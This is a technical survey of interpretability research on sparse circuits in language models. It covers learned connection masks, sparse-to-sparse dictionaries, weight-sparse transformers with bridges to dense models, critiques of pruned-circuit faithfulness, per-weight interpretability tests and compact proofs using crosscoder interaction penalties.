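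One hundred connections is still a small share of the possible total. A latent in the third attention dictionary has 16,384 latents upstream, across four dictionaries, and one such latent kept 169 connections, or about 1 percent. But this percentage makes the connections look sparser than they are, because it counts dead latents, which can't affect the latent. If only one in eight upstream latents were live and all 169 connections came from live ones, the latent would be connected to about 8 percent of the live latents upstream.

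### Exact zeros and small derivatives

The Jacobian penalty leaves weak connections in place, while a mask removes them completely. If a connection's mask entry is zero, changing the upstream latent by any amount, on any text, has no direct effect on the downstream latent's input.

This guarantee applies only to the replacement model. The original model may still use the connection in some contexts, and removing it may add to the error. Even in the replacement model, the guarantee covers only a latent's input before the TopK rule, so a latent can still respond to changes in latents it has no connection to. For example, if latent A raises latent B above the cutoff, latent C may drop out of the top 16 even though A has no connection to C.

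The same mask also applies to every token, while the large entries of a Jacobian can change from token to token. Suppose a latent responds to five inputs in each of 20 contexts, and no two contexts share an input. The Jacobian would have five large entries for that latent on any one token, but the mask would need 100 connections. The number of connections in a mask is therefore not directly comparable with the number of large derivatives. Drori considers both kinds of sparsity useful.

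Fixed connections are better suited to describing a whole network, because researchers can read them without first choosing a prompt. The mask also covers connections between all the layers, while a Jacobian SAE covers a single MLP. But because the mask is the same for every input, a connection that is essential in one rare context must either stay on for every input or be removed from that context too.

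### Memory

A mask needs an entry for every pair of latents in two dictionaries. With 16,384 latents in each, that is

16,384² = 268,435,456 entries

A six-layer model has 12 dictionaries, which form up to 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. Their masks would have about 17.7 billion entries in total. At four bytes each, the trained numbers ℓ that determine the masks would take up about 71 gigabytes. For each of these numbers, training also stores a gradient and, with an optimiser such as Adam, two more values, which brings the total to about 280 gigabytes. The virtual weights also take up memory, and those into attention dictionaries have a separate entry for every head.

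Drori's dictionaries were a quarter of this width, which reduces the total by a factor of 16 but still leaves about 1.1 billion mask entries for a language model with 70 million parameters. Memory grows with the square of the dictionary width and roughly with the square of the number of layers. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model has 10 million latents, which would form nearly 50 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues mention a learned mask like Drori's as a practical way to find the real weights, but they do not expect tables of this size to be feasible for large models.

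Drori proposes training without masks at first and recording which latents tend to be active together. Training would then continue with about 1,000 candidate connections per latent and all others set to zero. If each latent kept 1,000 candidates in each upstream dictionary, a mask between dictionaries of 16,384 latents would need about 16 million entries instead of 268 million.

This would probably bring back the problem with inhibition. Latents that switch each other off are rarely active together, so their connections would often be missing from the candidates, and training could not restore them later. Adding some candidates with large negative weights might help.

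The virtual weights need a separate solution because the software normally stores all of them during training until it has calculated the gradients. Drori suggests treating the upstream latents as constants in the gradient calculation, so that the software can handle one pair of dictionaries at a time. But errors in later layers would then no longer adjust earlier latents through the sparse connections.

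In a comment on his post, Drori describes a larger saving. On each token, only the 16 active latents in an upstream dictionary contribute. If the calculation also covers only the 16 downstream latents that are active in the ordinary pass, each pair of dictionaries needs 16 × 16 = 256 virtual weights per token. For direct connections on 1,000 tokens, that is 256,000 numbers instead of 268 million.

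The drawback is that the replacement would need the original model's activations to determine which latents can be active. As a compromise, Drori suggests taking the 1,600 downstream latents with the largest inputs in the ordinary pass and then applying TopK to them. This would need 25.6 million numbers for the same 1,000 tokens, about a tenth of the full table. It would also give the sparsely connected pass some freedom to activate different latents. These changes would not shrink the masks, so training would still need the list of candidates.

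### Why feature splitting multiplies connections

Most of the 169 connections come from latents that fire on the word "of" in different contexts. The downstream latent fires on capitalised words after "of", so a single input for "of" should have been nearly enough. Instead, the dictionary divided the concept among many narrow latents, an effect called feature splitting.

Drori gives the example of a downstream latent that responds to any animal. It might need separate connections from latents for elephants, lizards, cats and hundreds of others, when a connection from one "animal" latent would do. The number of extra connections grows with the number of downstream latents that use the concept. If 100 latents for particular animals feed 50 downstream latents directly, they need 100 × 50 = 5,000 connections. If they feed a single "animal" latent, which then feeds the 50, the total is 100 + 50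 = 150.

In Drori's experiments, the mask penalty did not stop "of" from being split, although a penalty on connections might be expected to favour the second arrangement. A commenter on the post had hoped that a similar penalty on gradients would discourage latents that make activations sparser but the circuit more complicated. TopK discourages the broad latent, because an "animal" latent that fires together with "elephant" takes one of the 16 places available on each token.

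Drori suggests Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first few latents to reconstruct the activations both alone and together with the rest. This encourages some latents to stay broad. However, he cites an argument by Lucius Bushnaq that the problem may be fundamental. Both "animal" and "elephant" can matter to the model's computation, so a dictionary should contain both. If the direction for "elephant" includes what elephants share with other animals, activating both latents adds the shared part twice and worsens reconstruction. Leaving the shared part out of "elephant" avoids this, but the latent then no longer represents the full direction that the model may use.

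Researchers can also group related latents by hand after training, as Ameisen and colleagues do. Grouping makes a graph easier to read, but it is slow and probably loses information, and it can be hard to decide which latents belong together. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The latents tended to become less general as the dictionary grew.

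That conflicts with Drori's other proposals. He recommends wider dictionaries to improve reconstruction, along with measures to revive dead latents. But wider dictionaries could split concepts further, which would add connections and increase the memory needed to store the masks.

### Predicting the next layer's sparse code

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) introduces S2S, a method that aims to make the latents at neighbouring layers correspond more closely. S2S changes what each dictionary learns to predict, and it uses no mask or penalty on connections.

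At layer t, an encoder and TopK turn the residual stream into a sparse code z_t. A decoder then predicts the residual stream at the next layer. The next layer's encoder, whose weights stay fixed during this step, converts that prediction into a second sparse code ẑ_t+1. Training minimises

‖ẑ_t+1 − z_t+1‖²

where z_t+1 is the code for the model's true activations at the next layer. Before this stage, the dictionaries learn to predict the residual stream itself with 64 active latents. The number then falls to 32, and training proceeds backwards from the last layer, which learns to match the model's output probabilities.

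Kaneko and colleagues measure correspondence by multiplying the next layer's encoder by the current layer's decoder, giving a matrix similar to the virtual weights. For each latent, they calculate the share of total absolute weight in its five strongest connections. On GPT-2 Large, this share averaged 54.5 percent for S2S, 37.4 percent for crosscoders (the next-best method), and 23.1 percent for standard SAEs.

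A control experiment shows that the sparse target causes the improvement. Kaneko and colleagues started from the same partly trained dictionaries and trained them for the same number of further steps, but kept the dense residual stream as the target. The top-five share was then only 31.4 percent. Reconstruction was slightly worse with S2S, which had an FVU of 0.142, compared with 0.137 for the control. On this model, S2S took 3.2 hours to train, compared with 2.1 for SAEs and 6.2 for a cross-layer transcoder.

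The top-five shares are surprisingly high for all the methods. GPT-2 Large has a 1,280-dimensional residual stream, and each dictionary has 20,480 latents. Two random directions in 1,280 dimensions have an average overlap of about 0.022, so a decoder vector's overlaps with 20,480 random encoder vectors of length 1 would add up to about 460. Five perfect matches would make up only about 1 percent of that total. Trained directions are not random and encoder vectors can differ in length, but the reported shares are so far above this estimate that an independent check would be valuable.

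Taken at face value, the result shows that S2S concentrates the weight in fewer connections without removing the rest, which still hold 45.5 percent of the total on GPT-2 Large. Nothing in the training objective sets any connection to zero. Kaneko and colleagues also note that their table leaves out the biases and the TopK rule, so it shows possible linear effects, not exact causal contributions.

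Another of their experiments shows that concentrated weights can mislead, because the codes they connect may correspond poorly. They trained a table that maps one sparse code directly to the next, without going through the residual stream. Averaged over eight models, its top-five share was the highest, at 76.6 percent, compared with 53.7 percent for S2S. But its latents' inputs at one layer explained only 30.9 percent of the variance in those at the next, compared with 58.7 percent for S2S and 32.3 percent when assuming that the residual stream does not change.

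The strongest S2S connections also seem to link latents for the same concept more often than they show how the model computes new concepts. In a preliminary test with 50 connections, one language model described the latents and another judged that 72 percent of the connected pairs represented the same concept. Such connections can help researchers follow a feature through the network, but they explain less about how the model combines several features into another.

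S2S may also miss much of what attention contributes, because each prediction uses only the residual stream at the current token. Researchers could test whether S2S circuits are simpler by keeping only each latent's five strongest connections, deleting the others and measuring how well the model still predicts text. Kaneko and colleagues report deleting latents but not connections.

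## Weight-sparse transformers as replacements for dense models (November 2025 to mid-2026)

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new language models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. A learned mask, by contrast, removes connections from a replacement model, while the underlying language model keeps all its weights. The researchers can interpret the sparse models without a dictionary because the features are the neurons and the individual channels of the residual stream. If the weight between two of these features is zero, they have no direct connection on any text.

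Leo Gao compares weight sparsity with other approaches in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Jacobian SAEs also aim for sparse connections, but the zero weights in a weight-sparse transformer guarantee that sparsity and leave no interference weights. But weight-sparse models are very expensive to train.

Studying a sparse model trained from scratch also explains only that model. To explain an ordinary dense model, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model together with bridges, which are learned maps between the two models' activations at every layer.

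### Keeping only the largest weights

Most of the models are GPT-2-style transformers with 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels. They learned to predict Python code that the researchers generated with GPT-4 base models. At each training step, the optimiser updates all the weights, and the software then keeps those with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.

For example, suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, which are currently 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. If an unusually large update changes them to 0.9, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.35, the software keeps 0.9 and 0.35, so the fourth connection, which was off, replaces the second.

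Training starts with every weight nonzero, and the number kept falls steadily over the first half. By the end, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network. They leave one part dense, a table that adjusts each prediction based only on the latest token. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs of tokens.

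### From a whole model to a task circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. In one task, a string opens with a single or a double quote, and the model has to close it with the same kind.

They define a node as a neuron, an attention channel (one entry of a query, key or value vector), or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

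For each task, the researchers learn a mask over the nodes, using a straight-through estimator much like the one in Drori's masks over connections. They keep the model's weights fixed and set every node outside the mask to its mean activation over the pretraining data. Training minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept, usually with a target task loss of 0.15. At that loss, the circuit gives the correct completion a geometric mean probability of about 86 percent. Finally, they rescale and shift the circuit's output scores to fit the task, though they are unsure whether this is principled.

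On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Matching the loss matters because a weaker model might have smaller circuits just by doing less. Performance on a task fell sharply when the researchers ablated only its circuit and left the rest of the model intact, which is evidence that the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

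Their main measure of circuit size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models even when two circuits have the same number of nodes. If 50 neurons read from 100 channels, a dense matrix gives 5,000 edges, while a matrix with one nonzero weight in 100, placed at random, would give about 50. A reader has fewer connections to follow in the sparse circuit, but a 16-fold difference in edges does not show that the sparse model needs one-sixteenth as many parts for the task.

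### Closing a string

The circuit for matching quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and its core is two neurons and one attention head:

1. The opening token, a bracket followed by a single or double quote, writes its embedding to the residual stream.
2. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of quote, so it works as a quote detector. A second is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones, so it records the type.
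3. In a later layer, an attention head takes its key from the quote detector and its value from the type neuron.
4. The last token of the string has a constant positive query, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the type to the last token.
5. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing quote.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening quote then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94 percent, of the attention. If the type is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 at the other tokens, the head writes +0.94 or −0.94, and which quote the model predicts depends on the sign.

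Gao and colleagues tested how well a constant could replace the query on general pretraining text. Fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. The constant therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the query's effect on the loss.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. With so few edges, a researcher might find the circuit by reading the weights, without choosing a task first. Finding a second circuit this way looks much harder. That circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its six channels have 283 edges, and components left out of the description add another 1,217.

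The bracket circuit provides better evidence of faithfulness, however, because it led to a prediction about the unpruned model. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket in 20. The model should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat. The unpruned sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. Unmatched brackets in a code comment also caused the sparse model to treat a flat list as nested, as expected from the circuit.

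The researchers studied three circuits by hand, choosing ones that seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. They consider the computation in the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, only partly interpretable.

### Capability, interpretability and compute

For a model of fixed size, keeping fewer weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, probably because the same number of connections can then go in more places. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

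The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. A GPT-2-style network with 8 layers and a width of 2,048 has about 400 million weights, not counting embeddings. If one in 1,000 is nonzero, only 400,000 affect the output, but a standard multiplication still processes all the zeros. Skipping them means using slower parts of the chip. On an Nvidia H100, the units for dense multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Training also calculates a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, since any of them might become nonzero later.

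The researchers see room for improvement but don't expect this kind of sparse model ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. Leo Gao (2025), in a forum post also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describes the main aim as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. Such a model would help explain larger ones only if sparse and dense models learn similar mechanisms. A little evidence suggests they do, because both predict many of the same tokens poorly. The overlap is about as large as it is between two dense models trained from different random starts. But two different algorithms could also fail on the same tokens.

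### Bridges to a dense model

Bridges are meant to make the correspondence part of training. Gao and colleagues start with a trained dense model and train a sparse model alongside it, with a bridge before every attention block and every MLP. Let h_i^d and h_i^s be the residual streams of the dense and sparse models before block i. Each bridge has two parts:

f_i: h_i^d → h_i^s

g_i: h_i^s → h_i^d

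The encoder f_i is a linear map followed by a rule that keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values. The decoder g_i is linear. Together they form a sparse autoencoder for the dense model. Unusually, its latents are the channels of another language model's residual stream, so that model's weights specify how latents at one layer affect those at the next.

This makes the sparse model a replacement in the same sense as a set of transcoders, but it replaces more of the computation. Drori's sparsely connected transcoders used the original model's attention scores and could not explain them. A bridged sparse model computes its own attention, so a circuit can show why a head attends to a token. But the sparse model could reach the same result as the dense model through a different attention pattern.

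Training adds three terms to the ordinary pretraining loss. The first compares activations:

L_NMSE = Σ_i [NMSE(f_i(h_i^d), h_i^s) + NMSE(g_i(h_i^s), h_i^d)]

NMSE is a mean squared error scaled by the size of the target. The other two terms compare predictions, using hybrid runs that switch from one model to the other. Let y^d be the dense model's predicted probabilities, S_≥i the sparse model's computation from block i to the output, and D_≥i the same part of the dense model. Then

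L_d→s = Σ_i KL(y^d, S_≥i(f_i(h_i^d)))

L_s→d = Σ_i KL(y^d, D_≥i(g_i(h_i^s)))

In L_d→s, the dense model runs up to block i, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the prediction. This trains the later sparse layers to do the same job as the later dense ones. In L_s→d, the sparse model runs first and the dense model finishes, which trains the early sparse layers to produce the information that the later dense layers use.

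The prediction terms catch errors that NMSE could miss. Suppose the type of an open quote accounts for 1 percent of the variance in the dense model's activations. A bridge that loses this information adds only about 0.01 to a variance-scaled error, but the hybrid run can no longer predict the correct closing quote, so its KL divergence rises.

Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense blocks would work. A four-layer model has eight blocks, and each could come from either model, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Only 14 of these switch models exactly once. The losses cover single switches, so Gao and colleagues call them a first-order approximation to the full aim. A sparse block could therefore work well after a long run of dense blocks and still fail between two dense blocks.

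To test the correspondence, the researchers prune the bridged sparse model to a task circuit and choose one channel that seems important and easy to interpret. They then change that channel and translate the change into the dense model:

change at token t = s · r · (a′_t − a_t) · g_c

Here a_t is the channel's activation on the actual prompt and a′_t is its activation on a contrasting prompt. The vector g_c contains the bridge weights that translate that channel to the dense model. The factor r corrects for a difference in scale between the two residual streams, and s is a steering strength between 0 and 1. If the channel is 2 on a double quote in the actual prompt and −2 on a single quote in the contrasting prompt, setting s to 0.5 adds −2 · r · g_c to the dense model's activations at that token.

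The first test compared a four-layer dense model with a four-layer sparse model on the quote task. The sparse model's circuit resembled the string-closing circuit, and one channel at the input to its last attention layer encoded the type of quote. The researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote and steered the model towards the channel's value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

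The second test used another sparse model trained against the same dense model. The dense model had to predict a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". A channel at the input to the last MLP was strongly negative on lines that began with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. Steering "return True" towards the channel's value for "while True" raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply than in the first test. The researchers interpret this as a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

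These results show that a channel found in a sparse circuit can lead to a direction that affects the dense model's behaviour in the expected way, but they are weaker evidence about the connections. A researcher could also steer the dense model without a sparse model, by recording the dense model's activations on the two prompts and adding the difference. The sparse model would add more if its connections also matched the dense model's. One test would be to cut the link between the quote detector and the attention head in both models and check whether the effect is the same. Gao and colleagues do not report such a test. They also give no reconstruction error for the bridges and do not compare the bridged model's circuits with those of a sparse model trained alone.

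The researchers call the work a preliminary exploration, which seems right because it covers two hand-picked channels in two sparse models matched to one small dense model. The abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still described the results as preliminary when the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Since even a small bridged model takes a lot of compute to train, the researchers suggest training one only on text related to an important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take less compute than explaining a large model on all text, but nobody appears to have published such a model as of October 2026.

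### Small circuits that the model may not use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the basic experiment on simple English stories. Drori trained one dense and three sparse models, each with two layers, and pruned them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing whether to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

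On both pronoun tasks, the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of them had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The models had between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights, so the comparison is less strict than OpenAI's, but it supports the same general result. The circuits also looked interpretable.

Drori then compared the circuits with the unpruned models and found four reasons for doubt.

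Pruning could find a circuit even for a nonsensical task. He changed the simple pronoun task so that the correct next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A circuit of about 30 nodes reached a loss below 0.05, which means it gave the correct word a probability of about 95 percent. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical task needed more nodes, but its circuit does not correspond to anything the model normally does.

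A pruned circuit could also leave out an essential step. In the sparse model, one attention head attended from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended to every token equally. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes were active almost only on names, a shortcut that was not available to the unpruned model.

Pruning changed the function of some nodes. In the circuit for two names, one node was positive on men's names in the unpruned model but negative on women's names after pruning. In the punctuation circuit, a node separated questions from statements after pruning, but in the unpruned model its value at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

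The last problem was that pruned circuits could fail on new prompts. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences where the two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. He ran pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits almost always failed when both names had the same gender. The unpruned model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent on those sentences, so it could not have been relying on the same rule.

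All four results are evidence against the pruning method, and Drori says they provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is promising. He did not run the same checks on circuits from the dense model, so the results don't show whether sparse weights make the problem better or worse. But they do affect the main evidence for sparse weights, because the 16-fold difference in size was measured on pruned circuits. If pruning finds substitutes for the circuits that both kinds of model actually use, the ratio compares the sizes of those substitutes. Drori proposes repeating the comparison with a pruning method that selects for faithfulness.

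Pruning can create such substitutes because deleting a node also removes its cancelling effect on other nodes. Suppose three nodes add 4, 3 and −3 to the score of the correct answer. The second and third always cancel, so the net score comes from the first. But a circuit that keeps only the second node scores 3 and looks like a good explanation. A commenter on the post who works on decomposing model weights reported similar problems and suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to delete. The adversary would delete the first node and restore the third, reducing the score to 0. A circuit made of the first node would still score at least 1. The commenter warned that the adversary needs limits, because it could otherwise break good circuits by exploiting noise.

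Normalisation can also make pruned circuits misleadingly small. The final LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size. When pruning removes most of what the model writes to the stream, LayerNorm magnifies the rest, so a few small contributions can decide the prediction. Fixing the normalisation scales at their values in the unpruned model made the circuits much larger for the same loss. This improved results on same-gender sentences for one sparse model but worsened them for another, so it is not a complete solution.

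Unlike OpenAI, Drori set discarded nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. He later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits, but with averages even matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes. Because the methods differ, it is unclear how often OpenAI's circuits fail in the same ways. OpenAI's bracket circuit correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model, which would be unlikely if the circuit were purely an artefact of pruning. OpenAI did not do the same manual study for the other 17 tasks.

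Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits do not pass causal scrubbing, a test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text, and swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. In early experiments, the requirement for irrelevant nodes was by itself much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The researchers still defend mean ablation, arguing that unusual activations should damage a circuit's performance much more often than they improve it. Drori's nonsense task shows that an optimiser can find the cases where they improve it, at least with zero ablation.

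They do not appear to have published a formal reply. One commenter under Drori's post may be a member of the team, having written that "our experiments" generally found the opposite result on zero and mean ablation. The commenter also praised the work and called the evidence about nodes and attention patterns "very crisp".

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights instead of task circuits. They asked whether a short description can predict where a weight matters across all the text a model handles. Their test changes one weight in the full model, so the objections to pruning don't apply.

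They set a nonzero MLP weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python functions meant to identify those tokens, such as one that returns true on the words "import" and "from". To score a function, they calculate the model's loss with the weight active only where the function returns true, and again with the weight active only where it returns false.

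Suppose the normal loss is 2.0000 and deleting the weight everywhere raises it to 2.0010. Restoring the weight only where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.0001, which recovers 90 percent of the damage. Restoring it only where the function is false lowers the loss to 2.0008, which recovers 20 percent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, so it is 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the function is true on no more than half of all tokens. A function that picked half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

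*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an earlier abstract of the study, reports that 17 to 35 percent of nonzero weights in sparse models are interpretable, compared with 5 to 9 percent in dense ones. The later paper reproduces these figures for a single sample of new text, but adds a stricter test. It scores each description on ten further samples and counts a weight only if its average score is reliably high:

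| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter figures are a better summary because they depend less on which text the researchers chose. (The later abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which matches none of the rates in the paper's table.) Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison, since both were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's rate is about twice as high as the dense model's on one sample and more than six times as high on ten samples.

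The percentages also depend on the language model that writes the descriptions. Across four language models, the rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four networks stayed the same. Some weights may fail only because the functions are too simple. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 with functions that could use only the current token, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. It scored 0.83 with functions that could also use up to eight previous tokens.

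A description that passes the test identifies where a weight matters, but not what it computes there. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found nine nonzero input weights on a neuron that responds to numbers, and most of the weights' descriptions specified particular kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits. These descriptions help researchers interpret the neuron's inputs, but not how later layers use its output. Since the test changes one weight at a time, it also misses weights that matter only in combination. Even so, its results are more direct evidence for sparse weights than the size of pruned circuits, because they show that some individual connections have stable, recognisable uses in the unpruned model.

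## Penalising features that meet at the same neuron (June 2026)

Weight-sparse models take a lot of compute to train, which is a reason to keep looking for simpler descriptions of existing models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a penalty for crosscoders, the dictionaries that use one set of latents for several layers. The penalty discourages several latents from driving the same MLP neuron on the same token, whereas Jacobian SAEs penalise connections between latents.

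The researchers arrived at the penalty while trying to turn a crosscoder into a mathematical proof about a language model. The proof doesn't yet work for a whole model, but one of its error terms comes from latents that meet at the same neuron, and training can reduce that term.

### Compact proofs

A compact proof of model performance establishes that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy (or at most a certain loss), and takes much less computation to check than running the network on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements of the form

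average of s(correct answer, model's answer) ≥ b

where s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the bound. Each proof has two parts. A program reads the model's weights and calculates b, and a mathematical argument shows that the program's result is a valid bound for any weights. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. The time that researchers spend finding the proof doesn't count.

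Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 one-layer transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. With 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, it was feasible to check every one. The average results were:

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |

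The cubic proof is named for its number of cases, which grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview with Daniel Filan (2025), Gross explains that the first large saving needs only the insight that the model finds the answer by attending to a single token. The sub-cubic proofs use more of what the researchers learned about the model, such as the fact that it attends more strongly to larger numbers.

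A proof resembles a mean ablation but is much harsher, because it has to allow for whatever values of the unexplained parts hurt performance most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. If an explanation leaves out little that matters, even the most harmful values reduce performance only slightly, and the bound stays close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

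Researchers had to write the early proofs by hand for each kind of model and task. A crosscoder could remove much of this work, because training produces it automatically and it describes every layer with the same latents.

### Following the error from layer to layer

The proof starts from a list u of latent activations for each input. If the crosscoder were perfect, decoding u at the last layer would give the model's output without running the layers in between. Because it isn't perfect, the proof has to bound the difference between the crosscoder and the model.

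Let a_ℓ be the model's activations after layer ℓ, and let D_ℓ be the crosscoder's decoder for that layer. If N is the last layer and y is the correct output, then

‖a_N − y‖ ≤ ‖a_N − D_N u‖ + ‖D_N u − y‖

The left side is the model's loss in a simplified setting that leaves out the embedding and the final conversion to token probabilities. The last term is easy to calculate because it involves only the crosscoder. The other term is the crosscoder's error at the last layer, and the proof bounds it one layer at a time.

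Let f_ℓ be the function that layer ℓ computes, and suppose the error before that layer is at most ε_(ℓ−1). Then

ε_ℓ = K_ℓ ε_(ℓ−1) + ‖f_ℓ(D_(ℓ−1) u) − D_ℓ u‖

is a bound on the error after it. K_ℓ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The first term is the old error after the layer has stretched it. The second is new error, which arises because applying the layer to one reconstruction doesn't exactly give the next.

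To bound the new error without running the layer on every input, the researchers introduce a function g_v for each latent v. It estimates what that latent contributes after the layer, using only its own activation u_v. The new error is then at most

‖f_ℓ(D_(ℓ−1) u) − Σ_v g_v(u_v)‖ + ‖Σ_v g_v(u_v) − D_ℓ u‖

The first part measures the error due to interactions, which is the difference between the layer's response to all the latents together and the sum of the separate estimates for each latent. The second part depends on each latent separately, so a program could approximate its values in advance.

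### Several latents at one neuron

In an MLP, latent v contributes

c_v = u_v (w_k · d_v)

to the input of neuron k. Here w_k contains the neuron's input weights, and d_v is the latent's decoder vector at the input to the MLP. The product w_k · d_v is fixed, much like a virtual weight, but it connects a latent to a neuron instead of to another latent.

With a ReLU activation, the neuron's output is ReLU(Σ_v c_v + b_k), where b_k is its bias. The proof approximates this output using only the dominant latent i, whose contribution c_i has the largest absolute value. Since a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, leaving out the other latents causes an error of at most Σ_{j≠i} |c_j|.

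Each term in this sum gives one value of the interaction metric. For a non-dominant latent j at a neuron where i is dominant, the metric is

I(i, j) = ‖o_k‖ |c_j| / N_ℓ

where o_k contains the neuron's output weights, so multiplying by its length converts an error at the neuron into an error in the residual stream. N_ℓ is the average length of the residual stream vector after the MLP, divided by its number of dimensions, and makes layers easier to compare.

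Choosing one dominant latent is a simplification. Gross told Filan that it seemed a sensible default, and that a high value would show where an explanation needs to cover three or four latents together. The paper also gives a version that keeps several dominant latents and calculates the interactions among them, which takes more computation.

The training penalty is a simpler version of the metric, without the output weights or N_ℓ:

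penalty = λ × mean of |c_j|

The mean runs over tokens, layers, neurons and the non-dominant latents at each neuron, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The researchers add the penalty to the crosscoder's reconstruction loss. The crosscoder can't lower the penalty by doubling a latent's activation and halving its decoder vector, because c_j would stay the same.

For example, suppose three active latents contribute 3, 1 and −1 to a neuron. The dominant latent's share of the total absolute contribution is 3/(3 + 1 + 1), or 60 percent. The other two have a mean absolute contribution of 1, so the penalty is 1 when λ = 1. If training halved those two contributions, the dominant latent's share would rise to 75 percent and the penalty would fall to 0.5.

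The metric can be pessimistic. With the same numbers and a bias of zero, the neuron outputs ReLU(3 + 1 − 1) = 3, the same as it would with the dominant latent alone. The true error is zero because the two smaller contributions cancel, but adding their absolute values gives a bound of 2.

A large value also doesn't necessarily mean that two latents interact. If they contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron, it outputs ReLU(3 + 1) = 4, which equals ReLU(3) + ReLU(1). The neuron only adds the contributions, but the smaller one still counts towards the penalty. If they contribute 3 and −1, the neuron outputs 2, whereas their separate outputs, 3 and 0, add up to 3. Only the second pair interacts nonlinearly, but the metric is the same for both.

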